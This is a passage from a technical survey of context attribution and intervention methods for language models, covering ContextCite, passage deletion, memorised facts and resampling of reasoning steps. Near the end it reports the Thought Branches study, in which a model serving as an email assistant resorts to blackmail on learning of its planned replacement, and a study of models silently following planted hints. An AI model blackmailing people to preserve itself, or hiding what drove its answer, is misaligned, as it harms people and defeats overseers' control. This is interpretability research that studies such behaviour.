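For the first model, deleting either the article or the history lowers the log-probability by 0.05, while deleting both lowers it by 3.86. With greedy decoding, the answer changes only when both are deleted. Sampling could easily miss the small effect of a single deletion. With 100 answers per prompt, we would expect about 95 to be 1931 with the full prompt and about 90 after a single deletion, and the standard error of that difference is almost 4.

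The second model gives the same answer even with both documents deleted. Training has in effect given it a third copy of the fact, which deleting text from the prompt cannot remove.

Rewriting both documents to give 1957 instead avoids this problem. The model is following the documents if it then answers 1957, but what it learned in training has overridden them if it still answers 1931.

### ContextCite

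Leave-one-out takes one run per passage, so long prompts need many runs. In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed ContextCite, a method that needs fewer. It makes 32 altered prompts, deleting each sentence with probability 1/2, and records the probability of the original answer under each prompt. It then fits a linear model that predicts the logit of this probability from which sentences are present. The fit sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the sentences' scores. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

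Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally lowered the answer's log-probability at least as much as deleting those chosen by other methods. When the prompt contained a hidden malicious instruction, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

Random deletion handles duplicates better than leave-one-out. In the bridge example, a plain linear fit for the first model gives the article and the history coefficients of about 3.4 each, although deleting either one alone lowers the logit by only 0.7. About a quarter of the altered prompts lack both documents, which reveals their joint effect. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information. If five sentences state the date, a random deletion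 removes all five in only one of 32 runs on average, and 32 runs have a 36% chance of never doing so.

ContextCite also misses some indirect effects. Suppose the prompt gives a man's year of birth and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite keeps the first sentence fixed when it explains the second. Deleting the year from the prompt then has little effect, because the year is still in the answer. Overwriting one number in the NASA flight recordings while keeping all the later ones would have missed indirect effects in the same way.

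Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out itself. Under an assumption about the model's stability, they estimate the effects of all the tokens to an error proportional to ε. The number of runs required grows like √(log(1/ε))/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

### Deleting passages from newer models

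In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) intervened on single passages in prompts for Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2. Each prompt contained five retrieved passages and a question from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from more than one document. The table gives the proportion of correct answers on 200 questions for Qwen and 100 for GPT-5.2.

| Intervention on one passage | Qwen-3 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
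| none | 58.5% | 69% |
| removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| replaced by a passage that doesn't support the answer | 27.0% | 49% |
| duplicated | 58.5% | 67% |

Jain and Vedam preferred to target passages that the model's output described as used and that the dataset marked as relevant, so these large effects are not typical of all passages. In a separate test, Qwen answered 22% of the questions correctly without any passages.

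They also deleted pairs of relevant passages for 51 questions. Deleting one passage lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 0.205 on average, deleting the other lowered it by 0.186, and deleting both lowered it by 0.493. Most of the gap between the single and double deletions can be explained without redundancy between the passages. If one question depends only on the first passage and another only on the second, each single deletion ruins one of the two answers and the double deletion ruins both. Compared with the worse single deletion for each question, the double deletion lowered F1 by only 0.046 more on average.

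Seven of the 51 questions were clear exceptions. For these, deleting either passage alone did no harm, but deleting both did. This pattern fits redundancy better than joint necessity, since deleting either of two necessary passages would have done harm. Jain and Vedam, however, call the passages "complementary" and suggest that they are jointly necessary.

*MeClear* (2026) finds the same weakness in leave-one-out tests of an AI agent's stored memories. If two harmful memories are interchangeable, deleting one doesn't improve the agent's performance. *MeClear* therefore scores memories with a method based on Shapley values.

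### Facts learned in training

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, rewrote retrieved passages to find out whether a model's answers came from the passages or from training. They looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, they counted the answer as coming from training.

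On 800 questions per model, the share of such answers rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, with about 15 billion parameters. It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, even though the passages now contradicted those answers.

These rates depend on the replacement. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. The largest Qwen model's answers included an objection to the altered source in about a quarter of all cases. An early version of the experiment left the original numbers in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates. The test also can't fully show what happened in the original run, when the passages matched what the model had learned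 in training, because, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, a model might use a passage and still not follow a false edit to it.

Deleting passages barely separated the two kinds of answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with all the passages and with none worked better, at about 0.79, but this mainly measures what the model knows. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the original answers without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

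Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled what three models knew by fine-tuning them on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then tested the models on prompts that mixed passages from that collection with passages the models hadn't seen. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages differently before and after fine-tuning. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. None of the methods could identify which passages came from the training texts. The best was right 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

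Fine-tuning can change a passage's individual causal effect, because the fine-tuned model is a different function. If it can answer without the passage, deleting the passage has less effect. Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful score should stay the same after fine-tuning, because the passage still supports the answer. That is reasonable for a measure of support, but not for a measure of individual causal effect.

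### Altering written reasoning

A written reasoning step differs from a retrieved document because the model's later text can depend on it. There are at least three ways to intervene:

- change the step and keep all the later text;
- stop after the step and make the model answer immediately;
- change the step and let the model write everything after it again.

The first leaves out any effect that the step has through later steps, and the third includes it.

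Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare the second and third. They studied 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences, that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model replaced it, discarding replacements with a similar meaning. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of final answers, which measures how much the answers change but not whether they improve.

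This is an average effect, and the control is whatever else the model might have written at that point. Selecting continuations by their first sentence avoids the problem we saw with the doctor who had perfect foresight. Everything the model writes after that sentence depends only on the text so far and on fresh random numbers, so no hidden factor influences both the sentence and the answer.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. In its 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal. Resampling showed that this decision sharply raised the chance of a correct answer. Making the model answer immediately did not reveal the effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion.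 Across the 20 solutions, sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt had larger effects than calculations when it could continue. Calculations had the largest effects when it had to answer at once.

The wording of a step poorly predicts its effect. In an example from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model checks its own work in two similar sentences, but only the second made much difference, raising the probability of the model's final answer by 0.42.

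*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) inserts errors instead of removing passages. Jia and Mu took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Out of 21,238 continuations, 27.8% followed the error to a wrong answer. The rate was 3.9% on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The kind of error mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. For example, numerical errors led to wrong answers about 16 times as often in hard arithmetic as in school mathematics.

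### Why the final answer can stay the same

In the other 72.2% of cases, Gemma reached the right answer despite the error. Jia and Mu infer that the written reasoning did not determine the output in those cases. That seems too strong, because the model could have redone the corrupted step using the question and the earlier correct steps, which were still in the text. Jia and Mu estimate that the model silently ignored the error in 45.3% of all continuations and openly corrected it in 26.9%. This split is unreliable, because the share of correct continuations judged to silently ignore the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that judged them.

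If deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, there are at least three possible explanations. The first is that the step was unnecessary. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) finds that reasoning models often settle on an answer abruptly, well before they stop reasoning, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. This is stronger evidence that the later steps were unnecessary than deleting them one at a time, because it removes them all together, so none can make up for the loss of another.

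The second explanation is that other steps contain the same information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on one step at a time, with the rest of the reasoning intact, revealed little about which steps mattered. It attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps. Deleting groups of steps would test that explanation.

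The third is that the model writes the removed step again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) defines an idea's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep it from returning. In the paper's scenario, a model acting as a company's e-mail assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. In the responses examined, the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

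The planning result is less convincing than it looks, because Macar and colleagues measure the effect of an idea's absence using only the continuations in which it never returns. A continuation that never mentions a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the removed sentence had. Selecting continuations by their later text therefore brings back the difference between observing and intervening, which selecting by the first sentence had avoided. This bias is more likely to exaggerate an effect than hide it, so the near-zero result for self-preservation is more credible.

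An effect can also be small because of the replacement text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail. A handwritten step may be so unlike the model's own reasoning that the model ignores it or quickly moves on.

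In a further experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected 40 solutions that adopted this answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model continue. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They interpret this as a sign that the hint had biased a real reasoning process, rather than the model inventing a justification for an answer it had already chosen. In either case, deleting the hint while keeping the reasoning would understate the hint's effect, because much of its influence is already in the remaining text.
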